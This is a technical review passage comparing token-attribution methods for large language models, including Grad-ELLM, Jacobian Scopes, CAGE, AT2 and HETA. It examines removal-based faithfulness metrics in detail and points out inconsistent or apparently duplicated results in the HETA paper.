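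Zhao and Aletras wanted to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that ordinary removal creates, but random zeroing only partly solves this problem. In the version Huang and Chan describe, each draw either keeps a token's whole embedding or zeroes it, so a single draw damages the prompt as much as ordinary removal does. The tests are soft only in that they average over many draws.

### Why larger scores do better

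Huang and Chan found that methods tend to do better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC when they give larger scores. The expected number of tokens kept in Soft-NS is the sum of the scores. If four tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 1.8 tokens are kept. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which rank the tokens identically, but only 1.16 tokens are kept on average. The unsquared scores leave more of the prompt intact in Soft-NS and remove more of it in Soft-NC, which tends to improve the result on each test.

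If a method gives every token a score of 1, Soft-NS keeps the whole prompt and reaches its maximum of 1. Soft-NC zeroes the whole prompt and also equals 1, even though the scores do not distinguish between tokens.

On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and Grad-ELLM kept 62, while the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG) kept between 18 and 21. The two methods that kept the most words also had the highest Soft-NS, with 0.132 for random scores and 0.138 for Grad-ELLM, compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the three gradient methods.

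To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power *α*, chosen so that the new scores average to a target share *π*. They repeat the test for *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. They call the corrected tests π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS. In the example above, a target of 0.29 requires squaring the original scores and leaving the squared scores unchanged, so both sets give the same result.

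The correction equalises the average number of tokens kept, but the result can still depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose we halve the original scores to 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. For the test to keep 1.8 tokens on average, *α* must be about 0.49, which turns the scores into 0.67, 0.50, 0.39 and 0.23. The ranking is the same, but the test keeps the top token less often and the bottom one more often than with the original scores. Gradient norms have no natural upper limit and gradient × input can be negative, so the result partly depends on how the researcher converts them to a 0–1 range.

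### Grad-ELLM and its rivals

Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on two sets of film reviews, the BoolQ set of yes-or-no questions, and two text-generation datasets. They averaged 15 random draws for each prompt and each value of *π*. Besides the gradient methods, they tested the last layer's attention weights, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and Value Zeroing, which zeroes token representations and measures the effect. The table gives the average area over the five datasets (higher is better) when the model recomputes its attention weights on each damaged prompt.

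| Method | Comprehensiveness, Llama-3.1-8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral-7B | Sufficiency, Llama-3.1-8B | Sufficiency, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| IG | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
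| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest comprehensiveness on both models, but neither lead is robust. On Mistral it is 0.003 ahead of DeepLIFT, and the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses was tuned on the same metrics. On Llama the lead comes from BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 and random attribution scored 1.89. On the other four datasets, Value Zeroing and attention have the highest average, 0.57, while Grad-ELLM, DeepLIFT and the gradient methods all average between 0.54 and 0.55.

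The BoolQ values are also hard to interpret. A Soft-NC above 1 means zeroing part of the prompt changed the prediction more than zeroing all of it. Since the Hellinger distance is at most 1, an average of 2.40 is possible only if *H_0* is below 0.42 on some prompts. Dividing by such small numbers lets a few prompts dominate the average.

Every method in the table beats random scores on sufficiency, but none leads clearly on both models. The methods beat random scores only when the test keeps more than about half of the tokens. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

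In the same tests on Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM again had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.420, just ahead of attention at 0.416. Gradient × input scored 0.372 and IG 0.366, both lower than random scores, which got 0.377.

When the test kept the original prompt's attention weights, Grad-ELLM's comprehensiveness rank dropped from first to seventh of nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B but stayed first on Mistral. The plain gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT did well on sufficiency for both models.

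### The Jacobian Scopes benchmark

Liu and colleagues used ordinary removal on a larger set of models, two sizes each of LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. For IWSLT2017, a set of translated talks, the model had to predict the last word of an English translation after reading the German original.

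They zeroed the top-scored 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word, Δ. They then computed

AOPC = Σ_i ½ (k_{i+1} − k_i)(Δ_i + Δ_{i+1}),

where *k_i* are the three fractions. The values are negative because Δ is a fall, so a more negative AOPC is better. The table gives the results for LAMBADA, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

| Model | Random | IG | Input × gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
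|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.10 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.67 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.64 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.43 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |

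The gap between random scores and the single-gradient scores is large. The weights in the formula add up to 0.15, so an AOPC of −1.17 corresponds to an average fall of 7.8 in log-probability, which makes the correct word about 2,400 times less likely. Random removal on the same model causes an average fall of 1.5, or a factor of about 5. However, the benchmark doesn't include a method that just removes the last few tokens before the prediction, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from choosing nearby words.

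The differences among the single-gradient scores are much smaller. Fisher Scope beat input × gradient in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but by only 0.02 to 0.11. Semantic Scope, which is the gradient norm of the correct word's logit, beat input × gradient in six combinations and lost in the other six, including all four with Qwen.

IG did much worse than the other derivative scores on LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, which fits the earlier finding that large gradients near the all-zero reference can dominate IG's sum. On both Qwen models, however, it scored within 0.01 of input × gradient on both datasets. Normalisation might explain this. If shrinking all the embeddings together hardly changes the model's output, the gradients along IG's path point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length, so IG ranks tokens almost exactly as input × gradient does.

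Gemma-3 4B was an exception on translation, where IG and Fisher Scope tied at −1.20, ahead of input × gradient at −1.17, Semantic Scope at −1.06 and Temperature Scope at −0.99. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's architecture may be responsible, because five of every six attention layers attend only to nearby tokens. But on the same task with Gemma-3 1B, a model from the same family, IG scored only −0.91, compared with −1.39 for Fisher Scope.

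### Why ignoring the target costs so little

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope compute their scores without using the correct word, but the removal test measures only the effect on that word. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that most influence the whole distribution also drive the individual predictions within it, and that this influence indicates causal relevance better than the sensitivity of one logit does.

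There are two narrower explanations. First, if the model already gives the correct word a high probability, almost any change to the distribution will lower that probability. Second, Fisher Scope depends indirectly on the correct word. When only two words are likely, it ranks tokens by their effect on the gap between those words' logits, and one of the two is usually the correct word.

The comparison methods' target is a logit, whereas the test measures a log-probability. Semantic Scope therefore also counts shifts common to every logit, which affect neither the test nor Fisher Scope. A fairer comparison would include the gradient norm of the log-probability, or of the difference between the logits of the two most likely words. If either matched Fisher Scope, then Fisher Scope's advantage would come from removing this common shift rather than from ignoring the target.

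### Removing sentences from reasoning problems

CAGE traces influence through the model's own intermediate text, so testing it requires a task in which the model writes several steps. Walker and Ewetz used 500 examples from each of three datasets: multi-step questions about long texts, arithmetic word problems, and a task of repeating facts from a list. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, highest-scored first, and measured the probability of the original output as they did so. A smaller area under the resulting probability curve is better.

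They applied CAGE to five underlying methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, and compared each result with the usual approach of adding up only the direct scores for the prompt. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, including those using a variant of the test that accounts for the sizes of the scores. The table shows results from the standard test on the arithmetic problems for IG and for removing one sentence at a time.

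| Model | IG, direct | IG, CAGE | Sentence removal, direct | Sentence removal, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.257 | 0.229 | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE reduced the area by 4 to 11 per cent for IG and by 21 to 26 per cent for sentence removal. On Llama 3 8B, sentence removal without CAGE did much better than IG with it, so the choice of underlying method can matter more than the graph. But sentence removal has an advantage in this test because it replaces sentences with the same end-of-text tokens that the test uses.

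A different test on the same arithmetic problems favoured IG. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompts and counted how many of the relevant ones received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. They used 250 examples for IG and 500 for sentence removal. With direct scores, IG put 55 per cent of the relevant sentences in this range on Llama 3 3B and 58 per cent on Qwen 3 8B, compared with 24 and 23 per cent for sentence removal. On Llama 3 8B, however, sentence removal did better, with 26 per cent against 16 per cent for IG.

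CAGE raised the coverage of sentence removal to between 42 and 44 per cent on all four models, but slightly lowered the coverage of IG on two of them. Attribution that is spread evenly across the relevant sentences scores higher on this test, which is appropriate only if the model relied on each of those sentences to a similar degree.

### Methods built from removals

We can also train a method to predict removal effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does this with AT2, which scores a token by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from every head. AT2 learns one weight per head by hiding random halves of the input from the model's attention and fitting the weights to the resulting changes in output. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new response takes less than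 half as long as one forward pass.

The AT2 evaluation used 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions and summarised articles, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B reasoned before answering. One measure was the fall in log-probability after removing the five top-scored tokens or sentences. The other was the rank correlation, across random removals, between the summed scores of the remaining tokens or sentences and the actual probabilities.

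AT2 consistently beat a gradient score and the plain average of all attention weights on both measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each example. It also did nearly as well when trained on a different dataset, so it had not merely learned the test datasets.

AT2's results are good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict removal effects, but weaker evidence against gradients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only one gradient score, the L1 norm, which is unsigned and so cannot predict that removing a token will raise the probability. AT2 was also trained on thousands of removals like those in the test, while the gradient score used none.

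Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a score directly as a removal effect. They compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average probability when other tokens take one token's place. As in input marginalisation, likelier replacements get more weight. A decoder-only model predicts only forwards, so they use Bayes' rule to find how likely each replacement is given the words on both sides:

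P(w | rest of prompt) ∝ P(w | earlier tokens) · P(later tokens | earlier tokens, w).

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so scoring one prompt can take hours of computing time on a graphics card.

The paper compared this score with input × gradient, a method that averages gradients between a reference and the input, and three methods that alter the text. In most cases, the score was better than the other methods or close to them on four measures of faithfulness. But the test covered only seven prompts on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is too few to rank the methods. The deletion test also resembled the score's definition because it replaced tokens.

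### Which rankings hold

The most consistent result is that derivative scores beat random ones at finding a small group of tokens whose removal harms the prediction. All five derivative scores did so in all 12 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested. Huang and Chan's comprehensiveness results on Mistral and the 70B Llama are less favourable, probably in part because their average includes cases where the test removes most of the prompt, which ruins the prediction almost regardless of which tokens are chosen.

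Studies disagree on whether IG outperforms gradient × input. Liu and colleagues found IG no better in 11 of 12 combinations, and Huang and Chan found that the two performed similarly, but Achtibat and colleagues found IG far ahead on Llama 2 7B. The sign of the scores may explain part of this difference. Achtibat and colleagues' test also removes tokens from the bottom of the ranking, which heavily penalises a score with unreliable signs, whereas Liu and colleagues' version of gradient × input has no sign.

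Attention weights are just as inconsistent. The last layer's weights had the highest sufficiency of any method on Llama-3.1-70B but came sixth of nine on the 8B model in the same test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging the weights worked especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

Fisher Scope had a small lead over the gradient norm and input × gradient across three model families and two tasks. However, only Liu and colleagues have tested it in these comparisons, and only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. None of the five papers includes CP-LRP, AttnLRP or GIM, the modified gradients that did best in other removal tests, so we can't tell from their results whether Fisher Scope would do better than those methods on the same prompts.

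## HETA, a score that combines curvature, attention and masking

None of these comparisons includes a score that uses the network's second derivatives. The most developed one for decoder-only models is Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which Pramanik and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. HETA doesn't use curvature alone. It gives token *i* the score

score_i = M_i (β S_i + γ I_i),

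where *M_i* is the token's share of the attention that reaches the prediction, *S_i* is a curvature score and *I_i* is the change in the prediction when the token is masked. The weights *β* and *γ* are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

### How HETA builds the score

The attention share *M_i*, which Pramanik and colleagues call a gate, starts from an older method called attention rollout. Suppose the final position places half of its second-layer attention on position 3, and position 3 places 40 per cent of its first-layer attention on "France". This route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the share for "France", and rollout adds up all such routes. HETA also multiplies by the size of the vector that each attention head passes on, because a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect. It sums over layers and heads, then divides by the total for the prompt, so the gates add up to one.

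The gate is meant to exclude tokens with no path to the prediction, but in a model with full attention every earlier token has a path, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. So the gate only rescales the prompt tokens' scores. It also ignores the feed-forward blocks.

HETA estimates the curvature score with the random probes described earlier, using only the token's own block of the Hessian.

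The masking term *I_i* takes one extra run of the model for each token. HETA replaces the token's embedding with zeros, an average embedding or a special marker, and computes the KL divergence between the original prediction and the new one. This divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the target's probability. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and masking a token raises the target's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. The token had been lowering that probability, so its removal effect is −0.41. Its KL divergence is 0.31, so HETA still treats it as important.

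Because the gate multiplies the other terms, a token gets a high score only if its gate and at least one of the other terms are large. In "The capital of France is", suppose "The" has a gate of 0.5, a curvature score of 0.4 and a masking score of 0.2. Its HETA score is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If "France" has a gate of 0.15, a curvature score of 2 and a masking score of 3, it scores 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 and ranks higher. But with a gate of 0.02, "France" would score only 0.05, even if the model could not answer without it.

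Equal weights also don't give curvature and masking equal influence, because the two have different units. If we multiplied every embedding by ten and had the model divide by ten before using it, the predictions and masking scores would stay the same, but the second derivatives would shrink by a factor of 100. The published algorithm doesn't put the two terms on a common scale.

Pramanik and colleagues describe the scores as conditioned on the target, but only the curvature term depends on which word we want to explain. The gate depends only on the position of the prediction, and the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Even the curvature term loses its dependence on the word if the Fisher information replaces the Hessian.

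### Own blocks or whole rows

The paper defines the curvature score in two ways. The main text and the algorithm use a token's own block of the Hessian, while the appendix adds up the token's whole rows, including the cross blocks with every other token. Only the appendix's definition would capture interactions between tokens such as "not" and "good".

HETA's masking term responds to "not good", because masking either word removes the phrase. In the example of the lawyer in Palm Coast, masking one fact changes little, and neither definition of curvature helps because the second derivatives are close to zero. Both facts therefore get a score near zero, regardless of their gates.

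It is unclear why HETA needs a curvature term if it uses only each token's own block of the Hessian. Second derivatives are usually used to improve a first-order estimate of what happens when a token is removed, but HETA already measures this by removing each token and rerunning the model. The masking term therefore reflects the token's own curvature and every higher-order effect, and misses only the interactions between tokens. The appendix likewise traces the error of a masking-only score to the cross blocks of the Hessian, which HETA's estimator leaves out.

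### What the theorems establish

The theory in the appendix defines faithfulness error as the difference between the fall in the target's log-probability when a set of tokens is removed and the sum of those tokens' scores. The main theorem is that, for small changes and suitable weights, HETA has a smaller error than either a gradient or a masking score alone.

A linear target contradicts this. Suppose ten tokens each add 1 to the log-probability, each with a gate of 0.1 and a masking score of 1. The curvature is zero. Removing all ten tokens lowers the target by 10. The gradient estimates also sum to 10, as do the masking scores. Each HETA score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so the HETA scores sum to 0.5.

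The proof starts from upper limits on the errors of the other two methods and subtracts HETA's curvature and masking terms from them. But adding a positive amount to an estimate can increase or reduce its error. In the linear example, the gradient's error limit is zero, so the theorem would give HETA a negative error limit, which is impossible because the error is an absolute value.

Another theorem, presented as showing that HETA is optimal, proves that some choice of the weights *β* and *γ* gives the smallest average squared error among all scores of the form *M_i*(*βS_i* + *γI_i*). The same would be true if *S_i* and *I_i* were replaced with any other quantities, even random numbers. The theorem does not compare HETA with methods outside this family, and the experiments use fixed weights of 0.5 instead of fitting them to the squared error.

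The appendix also contains a sound proof that a token gets a positive score if masking it changes the prediction. If masking moves half of the total probability to other words, the KL divergence is at least 0.5, so the score is at least a quarter of the gate, which is a weak guarantee for a token with a small gate.

### Shortcuts and running time

Full HETA needs at least one masked run and one Hessian-vector product for every token. Pramanik and colleagues propose three ways to reduce this:

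- **Low rank:** keep only the 64 most important directions of the Hessian.
- **Windows:** split a long prompt into stretches of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by half, and average a token's values over the windows that contain it.
- **Last layers:** compute curvature only in the last few layers, six in the case of Llama-3.1-70B.

On 2,048-token inputs with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, combining low rank with windows cut the time for 1,000 examples from 1,280 to 610 seconds and lowered the deletion AOPC from 0.60 to 0.59. A second table for the same input length shows a larger drop in AOPC, from 0.58 to 0.55.

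The algorithm makes the gates add up to one within each window, so a window of irrelevant text gets the same total as the window that contains the answer. Only the curvature and masking terms can then distinguish the two windows. The last-layers shortcut presumably takes derivatives with respect to the vectors that enter those layers, which already contain information from earlier tokens. As with Grad-ELLM, each score would then partly reflect that earlier information rather than the word at that position.

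The error limit for the low-rank shortcut again depends on which definition of curvature we use. It contains a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the length of an embedding, which is right for the random probes. For whole rows, the factor should be *d*√*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. With 512 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the factor for whole rows is about 93,000 instead of 64.

The reported running times are hard to explain. The paper reports 455 seconds for full HETA, including the curvature, on 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens with a single NVIDIA A100 graphics card. Masking each token in turn means 512,000 runs of the model. A model with 6 billion parameters needs about 12 billion operations per token, so masking alone takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 10,000 seconds at the card's peak speed. Reusing the computation for the tokens before the masked one would roughly halve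 that.

One possible explanation is that the prompts were padded to 512 tokens. The three public datasets in the tests have short prompts, averaging 35 to 50 tokens in the versions used in *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024). Masking every token in 1,000 prompts of 40 tokens would take only about a minute at peak speed. But then the timings would apply only to short prompts, as would the results for 2,048 tokens.

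Other figures raise similar doubts. The same three running times, 455, 330 and 305 seconds, appear in one table for 512 tokens and in another for 1,024, although doubling the length should roughly quadruple the computation needed for masking. The paper also reports a peak of 74.5 gigabytes of memory for Llama-3.1-70B on an 80-gigabyte card. The model's weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and the paper doesn't mention compressing them.

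### Results on public datasets

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on GPT-J, Phi-3-Medium (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B. LongRA contains prompts with a related pair of words and a distracting sentence. For example, one prompt mentions landing in Japan, then describes a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital", so the model should predict "Tokyo". TellMeWhy contains questions about why a character in a short story did something, and WikiBio contains the openings of biographies.

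HETA had the highest Soft-NC and Soft-NS in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its Soft-NC ranged from 3.7 to 10.8, while no other method scored above 2.15. The appendix adds ordinary deletion tests for GPT-J on LongRA. The methods tested there include GiLOT, a 2024 method based on optimal transport, and ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of many removals. The table shows both kinds of result (higher is better for both).

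| Method | Soft-NC | Deletion AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 |
| GiLOT | not reported | 0.59 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| IG | 1.87 | 0.52 |

HETA is far ahead of every other method on Soft-NC. On deletion AOPC, it leads GiLOT by 0.01, and the paper gives a standard deviation of up to 0.04 over three runs. IG ranks second on Soft-NC but last on deletion AOPC. The insertion version of the AOPC test gives similar results, with 0.51 for HETA, 0.49 for GiLOT and 0.42 for IG.

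HETA also has an advantage over gradient methods in all these tests, because it has already masked each token and measured the effect, which is close to what the tests do. Comparing HETA with masking alone would be more informative, but the deletion table doesn't include results for masking alone.

Another test replaced the internal vectors of highly ranked tokens with vectors from another run, instead of deleting the tokens. On GPT-J, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.78 for HETA's ranking, 0.62 for a ranking based on causal tracing, which also intervenes on the model, and 0.41 for plain gradients. Replacing the vectors of the top five tokens lowered the target's log-probability by 0.143 for HETA and 0.067 for gradients. HETA's figure corresponds to a drop of about 13 per cent in the target's probability. These results are better evidence for HETA than the deletion results,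 although the effects are small.

The paper presents stability as another strength. HETA's results changed by less than 1 per cent when the researchers varied sampling settings such as temperature, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for other methods. These settings don't affect gradients or attention weights for a fixed prompt and target, so the variation probably comes from the model generating different text.

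### What a Soft-NC of 10.3 means

The values in HETA's tables cannot be Soft-NC as defined earlier. That score is a ratio of two distances, so it can't be negative, but the tables contain values as low as −1.48. Soft-NC also can't be negative in the original version for classifiers, from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023).

Zhao and Shan provide the likely answer. Their tables report the logarithm of the ratio of a method's score to the score of random attributions, so zero means no better than random. A worked example in their released code confirms that the logarithm is natural. Pramanik and colleagues say they follow this adaptation but don't mention the logarithm.

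On this scale, IG's 1.87 means 6.5 times the random score, and HETA's 10.3 means about 30,000 times. The random scores in the code example average about 0.01. If HETA's random scores were similar, its raw Soft-NC would be about 300, so zeroing part of the prompt would change the prediction 300 times as much as zeroing all of it. Much smaller random scores would avoid this problem, and Zhao and Shan report a value of 7.6 in one case. The size of the attributions could also contribute, since methods that give larger scores do better on Soft-NC. ReAGent's scores add up to one, whereas HETA's have no upper limit, and the HETA paper does not explain how it turns them into probabilities.

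A more serious problem is that five rows of comparison-method scores in the HETA paper's GPT-J results match averages over six models that Zhao and Shan had already published, in most cases for a different method. The table shows Soft-NC scores on LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, in that order.

| Row for GPT-J in Pramanik and colleagues | Values | Six-model average in Zhao and Shan | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
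| IG | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 | IG | 1.865, 1.536, 1.384 |
| ContextCite | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 | Input × gradient | 1.423, 1.463, 0.490 |
| TDD-backward | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 | Gradient SHAP | 1.101, 1.892, 0.108 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 | LIME | 0.412, 0.249, 1.906 |
| fAML | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 | Attention rollout | 0.209, 0.047, 0.211 |

The Soft-NS values in these rows also match, for a total of 30 matches to two decimal places. For the same five methods, the LongRA results for Llama-3.1-70B equal Zhao and Shan's averages for OPT-6.7B, an older model. Four rows for Qwen2.5-3B are also identical to those for Phi-3. These matches can't plausibly be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain them.

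These rows therefore can't count as measurements of the named methods on the named models. For GPT-J itself on LongRA, Zhao and Shan report 4.885 for IG and 5.477 for ReAGent, roughly three times the values in HETA's table. HETA's 10.3 would still be higher, but the two papers may have used different prompts and rescaled the scores differently. Measuring HETA's lead would require rerunning all the methods in one set-up.

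### Passages with marked evidence

Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 passages in which the relevant part is known. Each starts with part of a story summary, continues with a science text that contains the answer to a question, and ends with the question. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the science text explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. The method has to explain the first token of the answer.

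GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the tokens in the science text that were needed for the answer, and the researchers kept the tokens that both had marked. Two human experts labelled 200 passages as a check. About 93 per cent of the tokens the models marked were correct, and the models found about 88 per cent of the tokens the experts marked.

The measure, called Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), scales each method's scores so that they add up to one over the passage. It then subtracts the story's total from the total for the relevant tokens in the science text. On GPT-J, IG had a DSA of −0.34, ReAGent 3.60 and HETA 4.80. HETA's highest value was 5.10, on Llama-3.1-70B.

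These values are impossible under the definition. HETA's scores are never negative, so if they add up to 1, the relevant tokens' scores total at most 1 and DSA cannot exceed 1. A method with signed scores could exceed this limit, for example with scores of 3 and −2. The main text adds up the scores of the tokens that the method selected as important, and the appendix adds up those of the marked tokens, but the limit is the same for both.

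The earlier versions of the paper don't resolve this. The workshop paper *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, calls the method HEAT and defines DSA in the same way. An anonymous draft of the workshop paper has the same definition and the same values, up to 5.10.

Even with a corrected scale, DSA would mostly measure plausibility, since the labels mark what a reader needs to answer the question, not what the model used. The relevant text also always comes second, closer to the question, so a method that favoured recent tokens would score well. Swapping the two texts in half of the passages would remove this advantage.

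### Taking HETA apart

The component ablation compares the whole method with its parts. In the table, the Soft scores and DSA come from GPT-J, and the last three columns come from a separate stress test on Phi-3. Noise sensitivity is how much the scores vary under small random changes to the embeddings (lower is better). Rephrasing is the rank correlation between the scores for an active sentence and its passive version. F1 measures the overlap between the top-scored tokens and the marked evidence.

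| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA | Noise sensitivity | Rephrasing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gate alone | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 | 0.031 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Curvature alone | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 | 0.087 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Masking alone | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 | 0.022 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Curvature and masking, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
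| Curvature and masking, equal gates | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 | 0.038 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Curvature alone has the worst noise sensitivity, rephrasing correlation and F1. Pramanik and colleagues explain that it amplifies tokens peripheral to the meaning. Its Soft-NC is slightly higher than that of masking alone. This is surprising because, of the three components, masking most resembles the Soft-NC test, which also removes embeddings and measures the change in the whole predicted distribution.

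Some of these results are inconsistent. Giving all tokens equal gates divides every score in a prompt by the same number, so the ranking should be the same as with no gate. Yet the rephrasing correlation drops from 0.68 to 0.61 and F1 from 0.79 to 0.74, which is more than the stated variation between runs. The full method's Soft-NC of 9.78 is supposed to be an average over the three public datasets, but the main results for GPT-J are 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8, which average 7.8.

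The table also cannot show how much curvature adds to the full method. Pramanik and colleagues write that removing curvature lowers Soft-NC from 9.78 to 3.12 or 2.23, but those are the scores for the gate alone and masking alone, so each version leaves out a second part as well. To isolate the effect of curvature, we would need to compare the full method with the gate and masking combined.

Another experiment includes that version, with different measures and results averaged over all four models. For the first column, the researchers copied internal vectors from a prompt with the evidence into one without it, then checked whether any of the top five tokens belonged to the evidence. Counterfactual AOPC uses prompts in which a plausible alternative replaces the answer. The fact-checking column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after masking the lowest-scored 60 per cent of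 tokens. The last column shows the overlap with the full span of evidence.

| Version | Evidence in top five | Counterfactual AOPC | Fact-checking | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | +3.7 | 0.81 |
| Without curvature | 0.77 | 0.53 | +2.5 | 0.72 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | +2.0 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | +1.6 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | 0.68 | 0.44 | +2.0 | 0.63 |

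Every part helps, but removing curvature does the least damage on every measure. The gate and masking together need no second derivatives and still beat ReAGent, the best of the comparison methods. They keep about half of HETA's lead over ReAGent on three of the four measures, but less than a third on fact-checking.

Setting the weight on curvature to zero lowers F1 from 0.89 to 0.82, and setting the weight on masking to zero lowers it to 0.68. Both versions should still include the gate, but their F1, noise sensitivity and rephrasing results are identical to those for masking alone and curvature alone in the ablation, which have no gate. Either the gate made no difference when it multiplied a single term, or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

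Pramanik and colleagues also replaced the curvature score with the squared gradient, which needs only one backward pass. On GPT-J, deletion AOPC fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.81, while the running time fell from 455 to 240 seconds. They conclude that second-order information contributes substantially. But squared gradients and second derivatives can differ greatly in size, and the weights stayed at 0.5, so the swap may also have changed the relative influence of the masking term. Rescaling the squared gradients to the same average size as the curvature scores would separate the effect of removing second-order information from the effect of changing that balance.

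## Why some scores pick out words of little meaning

Some attribution scores can give high ranks to function words or to the first token of a prompt, partly because of how the scores work and partly because of how transformers use these tokens.

### Which tokens score high

Pramanik and colleagues suggest that each part of HETA, used alone, overrates a different kind of token: curvature amplifies "high-curvature but semantically peripheral tokens", the gate gives too much weight to frequent tokens, and masking lets rare but unimportant tokens dominate. They did not count tokens by type, but infer these patterns from average results on removal tests and from the overlap with marked evidence. Such averages don't show which words ranked high. Their published examples cover only the full method. In one, a story about an uncut pizza, the top words for predicting "slice" include "pizza", "cut"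 and "knife".

Function words and punctuation make up about half of ordinary English text, so a random ranking puts one of them first about half the time. A score is biased towards them only if it ranks them first more often than that.

The evidence on gradients is more direct, but there is little of it. Liu and colleagues plotted gradients along IG's path for a single text, and the opening tokens and then function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. At the real prompt, "Columbia" had the largest gradient norm, so in this example "and" ranked first only on inputs that were not real text. Early tokens can also score high on a real prompt. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a random walk, Temperature Scope gave raised scores to the first few values, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention sink.

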